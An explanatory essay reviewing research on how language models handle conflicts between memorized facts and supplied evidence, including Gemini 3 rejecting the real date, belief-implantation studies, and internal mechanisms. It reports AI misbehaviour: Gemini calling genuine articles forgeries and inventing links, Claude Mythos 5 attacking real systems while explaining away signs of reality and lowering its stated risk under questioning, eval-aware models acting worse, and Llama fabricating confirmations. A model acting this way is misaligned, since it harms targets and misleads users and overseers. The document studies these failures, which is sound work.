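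It is also unclear whether the models that accepted the false claim had changed their minds or were playing along. The researchers excluded answers that a model labeled as hypothetical, but one of their messages instructed it to state the false claim "plainly as our shared ground", and GPT-4o's description of a lamp-like sun reads more like storytelling than a change of mind. A useful check would have been to ask the model immediately afterward to help plan a flight around the world. An answer that still assumed a round Earth would suggest that it had only been playing along.

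### Does an unanswered argument justify suspending judgment?

Sokol and colleagues found that models tended to keep their answers while they had a rebuttal and change them when they ran out. The models were responding to reasons in one respect, since they were following an argument, but they gave too much weight to arguments they couldn't answer.

A well-known "proof" that 1 = 2 hides a division by zero. A student who can't find the mistake should still not believe the conclusion. Suppose people have a 1% chance of meeting an argument they can't fault against a true claim, and are certain to meet one against a false claim. Meeting such an argument is then 100 times as likely if the claim is false, so someone who started with odds of a million to one in favor of the claim should still believe it at 10,000 to one.

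General skepticism deserves even less weight against a particular fact. A user can argue that a model's training might be wrong whether the Earth is round or flat, so the argument has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same doubt applies to the claim that the Earth is flat, so the argument could at most support suspending judgment about everything, including the skeptic's own premises, and could never support switching to the opposite view. A model that ends up asserting that the Earth is flat has made a worse mistake than one that suspends judgment.

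The argument targets the grounds for a belief, as undercutting evidence does, but it gives no specific reason for distrust like the red light on the thermometer. A record showing that somebody had corrupted the geography in a model's training data would be such a reason. The argument raises only the possibility of corruption, and models' long record of getting elementary facts right counts against that possibility.

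The models had accepted that they couldn't independently validate their reasoning, and that nobody may reject a claim without doing so. They could have restored consistency by giving up either of these statements instead of their rejection of the false claim. The requirement to validate all reasoning from outside before trusting any of it is far less certain than 2 + 2 = 4, and no human could meet it either.

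### Certainties that may not rest on evidence

Another view is that the models went wrong earlier, by treating the matter as open to argument. Sokol and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that some certainties, such as "I have hands", are part of the background against which people weigh evidence. These are often called hinge propositions because they must stay fixed for inquiry to work, as hinges must for a door to turn. Someone who seriously doubted having hands would have no clear reason to trust their eyes to settle the question.

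W. V. Quine described beliefs as forming a web. Beliefs near the edge, such as where a friend lives, are easy to revise. Giving up a belief near the center would require changes throughout the web because so many others depend on it, but Quine held that any belief could be revised.

In terms of probability, a hinge can be represented as a belief held with a probability of exactly 1. Its odds are infinite, so no evidence can lower them under Bayes' rule. A central belief in Quine's web would have a probability very close to 1, because so much else supports it, but enough evidence could still overturn it. On either view, a user's plea for trust should leave a model's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 unchanged.

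Certainty is separate from either role. A person can be certain of what they had for breakfast, though little else depends on it. Sokol and colleagues chose their five facts for how much else depends on them, and they regard arithmetic as a hinge and Madrid's status as the most peripheral of the five. They didn't measure whether anything in the models depended on these facts in the same way. They therefore conclude only that, under this kind of pressure, the models did not protect the five facts as people are thought to protect core beliefs, though the models may have other core beliefs or protect these ones in other circumstances.

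Protecting a model's beliefs more strongly would not always be an improvement. Sokol and colleagues note that core beliefs need not be true, and a paranoid delusion is about as well protected as a belief can be. If Spain moved its capital, a model that treated Madrid's status as a hinge could never learn of the change. Refusing to change an answer is right under empty pressure but wrong when a reliable news report contradicts it, as when Gemini 3 refused to accept the current date.

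## When a model would not believe the date: Gemini 3 and evidence dismissed as fake

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day early and found that it would not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. When he gave Gemini articles and images from 2025, it replied that they were all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It also listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and argued from tiny details that image search thumbnails were artificial.

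Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the reply, which included "My internal clock was wrong." Gemini reviewed the material it had called fake, apologized, and explained that its training data ended in 2024.

Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. If that prompt gave an old date, Gemini had some evidence that the year was 2024, and the articles he showed it had to outweigh that evidence.

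### Search results treated as a story

An outdated prompt can't explain what other users saw. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. Her system prompt gave the correct date, but Google's displayed summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter a "purely fictional scenario", partly because it mentioned GPT-5, a real OpenAI model. Gemini then returned its edits with no sign that it had treated the newsletter as fiction. Another user reported that Gemini often doubted the date when used in the coding tool Cursor, and sometimes doubted its own search results.

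Similar reports continued into 2026. In February, one user asked Gemini 3 who led the Department of War, the new name for the US Department of Defense. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its summarized reasoning described the news pages it had found as resembling satire or an alternate reality. On a question about the vice president hosting a show from the White House, the reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and included a plan to answer as if they were true. The user found Gemini's answers nearly always reasonable.

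Gemini's reasoning suggests that it was playing along with the search results, though anyone who saw only those answers would conclude that it had accepted them. GPT-4o may also have been playing along when it described a lamp-like sun over a flat Earth. These anecdotes can't show how often this happened, since people are more likely to post about a strange session than an ordinary one.

Playing along can also do damage, since invented details that would be harmless in a story can end up on a real website. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes how Gemini offered to add references to a website about current events. All the links were dead because Gemini had made them up, and it explained that it thought 2026 was in the future.

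### A larger test with recent news

Sun, Shang and colleagues tested seven models more systematically in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026). They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after the models' training data ended. They kept only claims that a model had misjudged without evidence, then supplied the sources that Wikipedia cited for the event. In a separate test on older claims, they gave the models false evidence against correct answers.

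| Model | Recent events: still wrong after reading correct evidence | Older claims: kept a confident right answer against false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |

Llama accepted nearly all the news, but it also gave up most of its confident right answers when shown false evidence, so it was mostly deferring to whatever it was given. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the generation before Gemini 3, rejected most of the news, but it accepted correct evidence more often for older claims. When it had been confidently wrong, correct evidence changed its verdict 44% of the time for older claims and 29% for recent events. When it had been unsure, the figures were 60% and 24%.

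This fits the anecdotes, but the model may instead tend to answer "false" to anything unfamiliar. That would hurt its score more on the recent claims, which were all true, than on the older ones, some of which were false. The researchers scored verdicts and not explanations, so the results can't show whether Gemini treated the evidence as fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also cautious about recent events when it has no documents. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), it declined to answer 99% of questions about events after its apparent cutoff, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, declined 13%.

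### How a suspicion can absorb all the evidence

Suppose a model thinks an article dated November 2025 is either genuine or a forgery made to test the model. If a tester could easily supply an equally convincing article, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the article gives the model almost no reason to favor either explanation.

| Starting probability that the news is real | After evidence with a ratio of 1 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 |
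|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The first row roughly matches Blair's Gemini at the start, since she reports that it often gave a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment.

Supplying more articles may not help. Someone who forged one would probably forge the rest, so ten articles from the same user can be little better evidence than one.

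Even strong evidence may lead a model to revise the wrong assumption. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes sharing a picture from a security camera. Gemini objected to the year, and the user kept supplying evidence until it accepted that he was somehow sending information from 2025 while it remained in April 2024. This is consistent with Quine's web of beliefs, in which evidence that contradicts a set of beliefs does not determine which one to give up.

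The reasoning described so far could be a correct use of Bayes' rule from a bad starting point, but some of Gemini's reasoning was worse. In February, it treated news as suspect because it was surprising. Any particular event is improbable a year in advance, but so is any particular story that a tester might invent. If a startling event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and a tester had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it up, a report of it should not change the odds that the model is being tested.

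The "dead giveaways" are even harder to excuse. If Gemini read ordinary details as signs of forgery because it already assumed the articles were fake, and then used those signs to support the assumption, it counted its suspicion twice. A model that reasons this way becomes *more* certain that it is being deceived when it sees genuine articles. McHugh's example of a paranoid delusion has the same structure, since the deluded person explains away every objection.

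### Why a model should expect to be out of date

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many tests that it came to treat every situation as one. She thinks this habit raised its test scores, so nobody at Google DeepMind had a reason to fix it. She was guessing without inside knowledge, and nobody has tested the idea.

The training text alone may cause the error. If it ends in 2024, anything in it about events in 2025 is a forecast, a story or a mistake. Treating later dates as fiction is therefore accurate for the training data, but not once people start using the model.

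Models seem to treat the end of their training data as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models fragments such as "In 2030 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb like "was" or a present or future one like "is" or "will". They took the year at which the past tense was no longer more likely as the model's implied present. They also asked models directly for the year. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within about one year of the end of the training data.

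The researchers then stated a different current year in the system prompt, trying each year from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained with such prompts gave the stated year when asked 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the stated year, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time. A model can therefore repeat the date it was given while still writing as if it were earlier. However, verb tense is a narrow measure of what date a model assumes, and many of the years were too far off to be credible. The study did not include Gemini.

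A model can infer that its training data is old without seeing any articles, because developers collect the data before releasing the model, and people then use the model for months or years. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 with training data that, by its own account, went up to 2024. It should have assigned 2025 a far higher probability than 2024 even before Karpathy showed it anything.

Gemini conflated two claims, that someone was tricking it and that the year was still 2024. Even good evidence of a trick or a test would not have been evidence that the year was 2024, because tests also take place after developers collect the training data.

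Doubt about a date is justified in other cases. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) studied how the date in a system prompt affects test scores. Llama's standard prompt gives both the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff, December 2023. Some replacement dates lowered scores by at least 10 points, and with those dates the Llama models refused the task or questioned the date in 11% to 52% of replies. In one reply, the model wrote that July 1, 1963, was not a valid date. Its suspicion was justified, since nobody could have used the model 60 years before its data ended, but this was a poor reason to refuse a task that doesn't depend on the date.

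### What evidence could settle the question

To distinguish real news from a test, a model needs evidence that is hard to fake. Pasted articles are easy to fake. A live search is harder to fake because the model chooses the query, so a tester would have to prepare convincing pages for whatever it might look up. The model could search for an obscure subject and check whether unrelated websites give the same details.

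This may be why searching persuaded Gemini in Karpathy's session. Another possibility is that Gemini gives more weight to anything a tool returns, whether or not the tool is harder to fake. Kawada and Kellis found that models held less firmly to their own answers when a tool returned a contradicting number than when a user stated it.

A search can't settle the matter completely, because a tester could also simulate the search engine, but its results must be able to lower a model's suspicion as well as raise it. Blair reports that Gemini often searched to find out whether it was in a simulation, and often became surer that it was. A model that expects to become more suspicious whatever it finds is not using the search as a test. Under Bayes' rule, the probability it expects to have after the search, averaged over the possible results, must equal the probability it has now. If a model thinks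 there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, and a search has an even chance of raising that to 80%, the other results must lower it to 20% on average.

### Real events with forged pictures

Some of Gemini's caution was reasonable, because forged pictures are common. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a picture spread that seemed to show him in custody on a tarmac. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* reports that the picture carried the invisible watermark of Google's image generator. A model would have been right to call the picture fake, but that would not show that the capture never happened, since people also forge pictures of real events.

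ChatGPT went much further when the magazine Wired asked about the capture a few hours after it happened. It replied, "That didn't happen," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation, while Claude and Google's model got the news right.

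Wired's question was only weak evidence of a capture, but ChatGPT had almost no evidence against one. Its training data would contain no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not one took place, so the lack of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Without a search, ChatGPT should have said that it could not know.

A lack of reports is evidence against an event only if the reader would have seen reports had it happened. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) includes a model's verdict on a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. The model reasoned that a large impact would be major news worldwide and that no credible reports existed. This argument is good only if the reader has up-to-date news, not if their information stopped a year earlier. The same study found that a model given search results treated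 a lack of evidence as proof that an event had not happened. It also found that a model without search results called a real construction accident fake because the injury seemed too improbable.

### Claude and the signs of a real network

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can change what it does as well as what it says. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* describes tests in which Gemini sometimes took more undesirable actions when its reasoning treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

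In September 2026, Anthropic published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, about Claude models that had broken into real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They therefore had a much better reason than Gemini to expect a simulation at first. Anthropic still concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they disregarded or misread signs that their surroundings were real.

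The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the exercise, the model attributed 72% of the pieces to the simulation and clearly attributed about 1% to real systems. It did not address where the rest came from.

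Part of that gap is justified, because the separate copies were asked directly and had not read the earlier statement about internet access. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation can reasonably attribute one realistic result to the simulation. But seven independent results that each favor reality by 2 to 1 together favor it by 128 to 1, which is enough to make reality more likely. Mythos 5 explained the signs away one by one, and even interpreted real security companies' reactions as part of the exercise.

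Another Claude model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would look identical to the real internet, so no observation could count against that conclusion. The reason to reject it is that it was improbable to begin with, since hardly anyone would build such a replica for a security exercise. The model eventually recognized its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise.

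Recognizing the evidence did not always change what a model did. In one replay, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11% of cases, rising to 88% when the signs of reality were stronger. But it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon the original route, although it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

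Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that claim as too strong because the claim relied on what the models wrote. When researchers asked Mythos 5 partway through whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when they said the operators would not read its answer. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%, although the question contained no new evidence about the target.

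## How models settle a conflict internally and what they report

A model's account of its beliefs may be unreliable, as in the Claude break-ins. With open models, researchers can also record and alter the internal calculations that produce an answer. Some have done this to find out how a model chooses between its memory and a document, while others have checked whether its reply mentions that the two disagree.

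### Heads for memory and heads for context

Attention heads are small components of a language model that copy information from one position in the text to another. A typical model has several in each layer. Their outputs and those of the model's other components add up to a score for each possible next word, and a higher score makes a word more probable.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that affect conflicts about capital cities. They told small models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They could calculate how much each head raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London" because the model adds the heads' outputs together. Of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, one consistently favored the memorized capital and another favored the capital in the prompt.

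Multiplying the memory head's contribution by −0.7 raised the model's rate of giving the false capital from 26% to 86% and lowered its rate of giving the memorized one from 43% to 4%, across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. Strengthening the memory head raised the rate of memorized answers only to 50%.

The head probably did something narrower than switch the model between memory and context. Multiplying by a negative number reverses a head's contribution, so the altered head pushed the model away from the memorized capital. The words the head promoted were mostly geographical, which suggests that it supplied place names and did not determine which source was right. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a computer chip, the model gave fewer memorized answers and also fewer answers from the prompt.

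Later work also undermined the idea that each head has one role. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that some heads contribute to memorized and contextual answers at the same time. According to a summary of that work in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), heads can also switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Altering one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model answer from memory or from a document.

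### Adding up the log odds

Another group tried to predict a model's behavior with a formula, without tracing individual heads. Bayes' rule becomes a sum when the odds are in logarithms, as in Kawada and Kellis's equation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that examples in a prompt and steering vectors both contribute to a sum of this kind:

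log(odds of the target behavior) = *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*) + *a* × *m*

Here *b* is the log of the starting odds, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *γ* sets how much the examples count. If *α* is 0, every example counts equally. At higher values, each new example adds less than the one before. The steering vector has strength *m*, and *a* converts that strength into log odds.

Suppose *b* is −6, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, so that *N* examples add the square root of *N* to the log odds. The probability of the behavior starts at about 0.25% and rises to 27% after 25 examples, 50% after 36 and 73% after 49, so most of the change happens over a fairly small range of examples. If steering adds 3 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50% after nine examples, because the model starts closer to 50% and the examples add as much as before.

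Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the speaker would make a certain statement, with answers that fit a particular personality, such as a narcissist's. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need before the new personality became more likely than not.

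A constant shift from steering fits one of the coin-toss results. When Li and colleagues steered at every position, new tosses did not remove the effect. After a one-time push, however, sixteen tosses undid most of the effect in two models. The personality tests are weak evidence about conflicts over facts. Every example supported the target personality, so the model never had to deal with evidence on both sides, and it may have been imitating a character without changing any belief.

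Later examples have less effect, which is reasonable if they mostly repeat what the earlier ones made clear. If the examples are independent and equally strong evidence, they should all count the same, so *α* should be zero and the diminishing effect would be a mistake.

### Weighing evidence or competing routes

The additive formula doesn't prove that a model weighs evidence. The difference between two words' scores is the log of the odds between them, and each score is a sum of contributions from many components, apart from a final rescaling. The log odds of "Warsaw" over "London" would therefore be a sum even if one part of the model retrieved the memorized capital, another copied the one in the prompt, and no part assessed either source.

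To tell the two possibilities apart, we need to know what increases or decreases each contribution. If the model weighs evidence, its memory should count for more when it has better grounds for that memory, the document should count for more when the document is more reliable, and irrelevant changes should make no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiment with 31 models and varied several features of the prompt.

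| Change to the prompt | Effect expected if the model weighs evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about a better-known country | More memorized answers | Clearly more in 17 of 31 models |
| A coherent passage supports the false capital | More answers from the prompt | More in all 31 models |
| The question has different wording | None | The rate of memorized answers changed by up to 95 percentage points |
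| Text about plant cells separates the false statement from the question | None | Large changes, up in some models and down in others |

The first two results are consistent with Bayes' rule, but they have other explanations. A model may retrieve the capital of a well-known country more strongly because it has seen the name more often. The supporting passage may work partly by adding text, since unrelated prose of the same length had a comparable effect in the Pythia models. Adding about 128 tokens of text about plant cells raised one Pythia model's rate of giving the false capital from 29% to 93%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar finding that irrelevant passages made six models disregard their trained answers more than 60% of the time.

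The last two results are strong evidence that something other than the quality of the evidence affects the outcome. The largest change in wording was between a direct question and a sentence beginning "Of course" for the model to complete. That phrase may hint at the answer the user expects, but text about plant cells gives no information about Poland or what the user wants.

One of the 2023 results is harder to explain as a simple contest between signals. Yu and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept a false capital when the city was well known. If familiar names just had stronger signals, models should have accepted London more often than an obscure city. A reader who weighs evidence would show the same pattern as the models, because anyone who knows that London is the capital of the United Kingdom has a good reason to doubt that it is also Poland's. Fewer readers know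 that Palikir is the capital of Micronesia, so fewer would have the same reason to doubt a claim that it is Poland's capital.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) favors the view that conflicting pieces of knowledge compete inside a model, at least when the model learned both in training. In four models, these conflicts appeared in a small number of attention heads in the last few layers. The paper tentatively suggests that separate groups of components retrieve different pieces of knowledge and that the prompt determines which signal is strongest. It found no single mechanism that resolves all conflicts.

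A contest between signals could still amount to weighing evidence if each signal's strength depended on the reliability of its source. To test this, researchers could attribute the same false sentence to an atlas in one prompt and to a joke page in another. If the model repeated the false claim more often when it came from the atlas, they could copy the internal activity responsible for that difference from the first prompt into the second. It would be good evidence that the model represents reliability in general if the same activity also made it repeat false claims from joke pages about drug doses and dates. An effect limited to capital cities, like that of the memory head, would suggest a collection of narrower mechanisms.

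### Facts implanted by prompting, editing and training

Researchers have also compared the results of giving a model the same false fact in different ways. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used three methods:

- They put the fact in the system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- They edited the model's weights directly, with a method that changes the link between two concepts.
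- They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Direct editing worked poorly. The other two methods led the model to use the false fact in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote recipes.

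The two models responded differently when the researchers challenged them. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The model with the claim in its prompt then gave the real result, but the model trained on documents containing the claim still reported that the amendment had passed. Trained models also mostly kept their implanted claims through four rounds of argument with another model, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

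Here too, the prompted model had followed a false statement without losing what it already knew. It was reasonable for the model to change its answer, because the warning was undercutting evidence and the prompt was an obvious possible source of the false information. The trained model had a harder problem because it had no obvious way to tell which of its many beliefs were recent. But the other model's arguments included real contradictions between the implanted fact and things the trained model already knew, which should have lowered its confidence in that fact.

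A model can also be confident in a memorized fact without having good grounds for it. The 40,000 documents all elaborated a single invented story, so they were closer to copies than to independent reports. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the facts that contradicted basic knowledge. When asked about the documents directly, the models easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy. Training therefore did not discount unreliable text the way a careful reader would.

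Trained models gave up many of the implanted facts when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model accepted search results supporting the false account about as readily, even though it had learned the true one. The corrections therefore seem to come from a general tendency to accept search results rather than an ability to recognize the truth.

### Does the model still register the fact as false?

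Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. It mostly classified the implanted facts as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training. A stricter probe could identify most of the implanted facts as false, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. This probe may have detected unusual wording rather than disbelief, because the invented documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often.

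Sutradhar and Roger (2026) got a different result for prompted facts in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put a false fact in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and used a method that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. When the model went along with the fact, its answer almost always named the prompt as the source. The model seems to have been repeating the prompt's claim while still representing it internally as false.

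The two studies used different models and different methods of examining them, and Slocum and colleagues chose prompts to be as convincing as possible. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so neither result establishes what happens inside a model when it follows a document.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts and tested it on new ones. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%, and the words suggesting falsehood largely disappeared from the middle layers. But under repeated objections, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

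In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they point out that the model may only have learned to hide where the fact came from. Any test that treats silence about the source as a sign of belief has this weakness.

### Silent and flagged adoption

Most users see only the answer, so they depend on it to mention any conflict between a document and the model's memorized facts. Luo and colleagues, who ran the tests with forged passages described earlier, also wrote new documents, each arguing for a plausible wrong answer to one of 86 questions on health, psychology and economics. All five of their models could reliably answer these questions without a document.

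Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending up with the document's answer. In silent adoption, the more common one, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but gives the document's answer anyway. With the page about the Eiffel Tower, the two might look like this:

| | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Silent adoption | The tower opened in 1887. |
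| Flagged adoption | I remember 1889, but this page gives 1887, so I'll answer 1887. |

A model may register a conflict without mentioning it in its answer, although Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the short justification meant for the user, so they sometimes detected the conflict and then left it out. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentioned conflicts much more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

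They treat flagged adoption as a failure to act on what the model has noticed, which would make it a failure of reactivity. That is right if the model had better grounds for its own answer than for the document's. But a model that is 90% sure of 1889 should switch to 1887 after reading a source that is right 95% of the time, and it is most honest if it says that it is switching. The documents in this experiment were always wrong, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. Flagged adoption is also less harmful than silent adoption because the user learns there is something to check.

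Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict, but those that did kept the right answer more often. Mentioning the conflict could have helped the models resist the document, because they wrote the justification before the final answer. But a model that already favored its own answer would also have more reason to mention the conflict, and an implausible document makes both flagging and resistance more likely. Researchers could test whether getting models to mention conflicts makes them more accurate by giving a model the same document in two separate runs and asking it to check for conflicts before answering in only one of them.

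In another part of the study, the models had to use the false document in a practical task, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the others. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when many people might rely on the result, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it complied. The models distinguished less clearly between the document's claims and their own knowledge when the document was more formal. Errors could therefore be harder to trace in formal documents, which people are more inclined to trust.

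A model that flagged every document would not be responding to evidence, and neither would one that rejected every document. Luo and colleagues therefore included documents that supported the correct answer. The models flagged far fewer of these, though they occasionally reported a conflict where there was none.

### Nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers

A model's explanation of its choice may reveal little about what decided it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. The study used 200 questions and eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. In one condition, the model saw its earlier answer and then a source that contradicted it. In another, the prompt included an instruction to use its own knowledge and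 a warning that the document might contain errors.

In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then used a program to score how similar in meaning the model's reasoning was in the two conditions. A score of 1 means the program treats two texts as equivalent.

| Pairs of reasoning from the same model | Average similarity |
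|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered a claim that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then rejected the claim once and accepted it the other time, saying there might be another person with the same name.

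Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the written reasoning displays the model's knowledge rather than explaining its decision. The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Any two passages about the same astronomer will score high, and a careful person could cite the same facts before reaching either conclusion. The passages should differ in how much trust they express in the source, but he removed phrases about the source before comparing them. The two conditions also used different instructions, which can justify different answers from the same facts.

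The sample is too small to say much about individual models. One contributed only three of the 71 pairs and another six. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably differed with its answer, and that result is based on 12 pairs. Jeripity Venkata read five of those pairs and found that GPT-4o stated specific facts after seeing its earlier answer, but wrote that it lacked specific knowledge when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge.

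Sometimes the explanations were false. Llama 4 Maverick was asked where The Hague is and given a document that placed it in Douglas County. It claimed to have found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic search suggested that 15% of Llama's answers that followed a document claimed independent knowledge of this kind, though a manual check put the figure closer to 9%. Inventing a confirmation is worse than silently adopting the document's claim, because the user seems to have two sources when there is only one.

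The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative than their arguments. On little-known subjects, models gave somewhat higher ratings when they already knew the answer, and models that gave lower ratings were more likely to follow the document. Jeripity Venkata therefore recommends that people monitoring a model pay more attention to its stated confidence than to its reasoning. But prior knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and one version of Gemini gave the maximum rating 91% of the time.

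## Whether these results show belief and reason-responsiveness

Researchers can treat the answers and probabilities measured in these experiments as beliefs without assuming that models really have beliefs. Whether they do depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. On some accounts, a state is a belief only if evidence can change it, so the experiments are directly relevant to whether models have beliefs in that sense.

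### Resistant beliefs and masked capacities

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, argues that believing something requires the capacity to rationally update that belief in response to evidence. She starts from what people use the concept of belief for, which includes telling each other whose mind they could change by offering evidence. If you say a friend believes a shop is closed, you imply there would be some point in showing the friend its opening hours.

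Many beliefs resist evidence, and Flores still counts them as beliefs. She holds that distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep a belief can mask a person's capacity to respond to evidence. Her hardest case is clinical delusion. In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, Flores (2021) considers the argument that delusions are beliefs and do not respond to evidence, so belief does not require responsiveness. She replies that patients go to some trouble to avoid evidence against their delusions, which would be pointless if the evidence could have no effect. Many also give up a delusion in therapy when they confront such evidence.

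She does exclude attitudes that no evidence could change, along with fixed reactions such as caterpillars' movement toward light. This normally leads them up a tree to food, but if someone puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve. She also excludes attitudes that change only through repeated association, since a single piece of evidence can change a belief.

Language models easily meet the requirement to change after one piece of evidence, because a single sentence changed their answers about film directors. That could still be a fixed reaction like the caterpillar's, since four of the five models followed the sentence almost as often on famous films as on obscure ones. ClashEval counts against that explanation, because GPT-4o accepted 45 mg of olanzapine from one altered page but rejected 300 mg from another. A model that always copied the page would have given both wrong doses.

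A researcher could blame any failure on a mask, so the idea needs a test. Flores proposes that an attitude is not a belief if someone receives evidence in good conditions, with no masks at work, and still doesn't update it rationally. To apply this test to a model, a researcher has to remove the suspected mask without adding evidence or hinting at the answer. The coin-toss experiments came close to doing this. How a prompt presented the tosses mattered much less once models could reason in writing before they answered. The evidence had not changed, so the demand for an immediate answer was probably masking an ability the models already had. Needing to reason in writing doesn't count against that ability, just as needing paper doesn't count against someone's ability to do long division.

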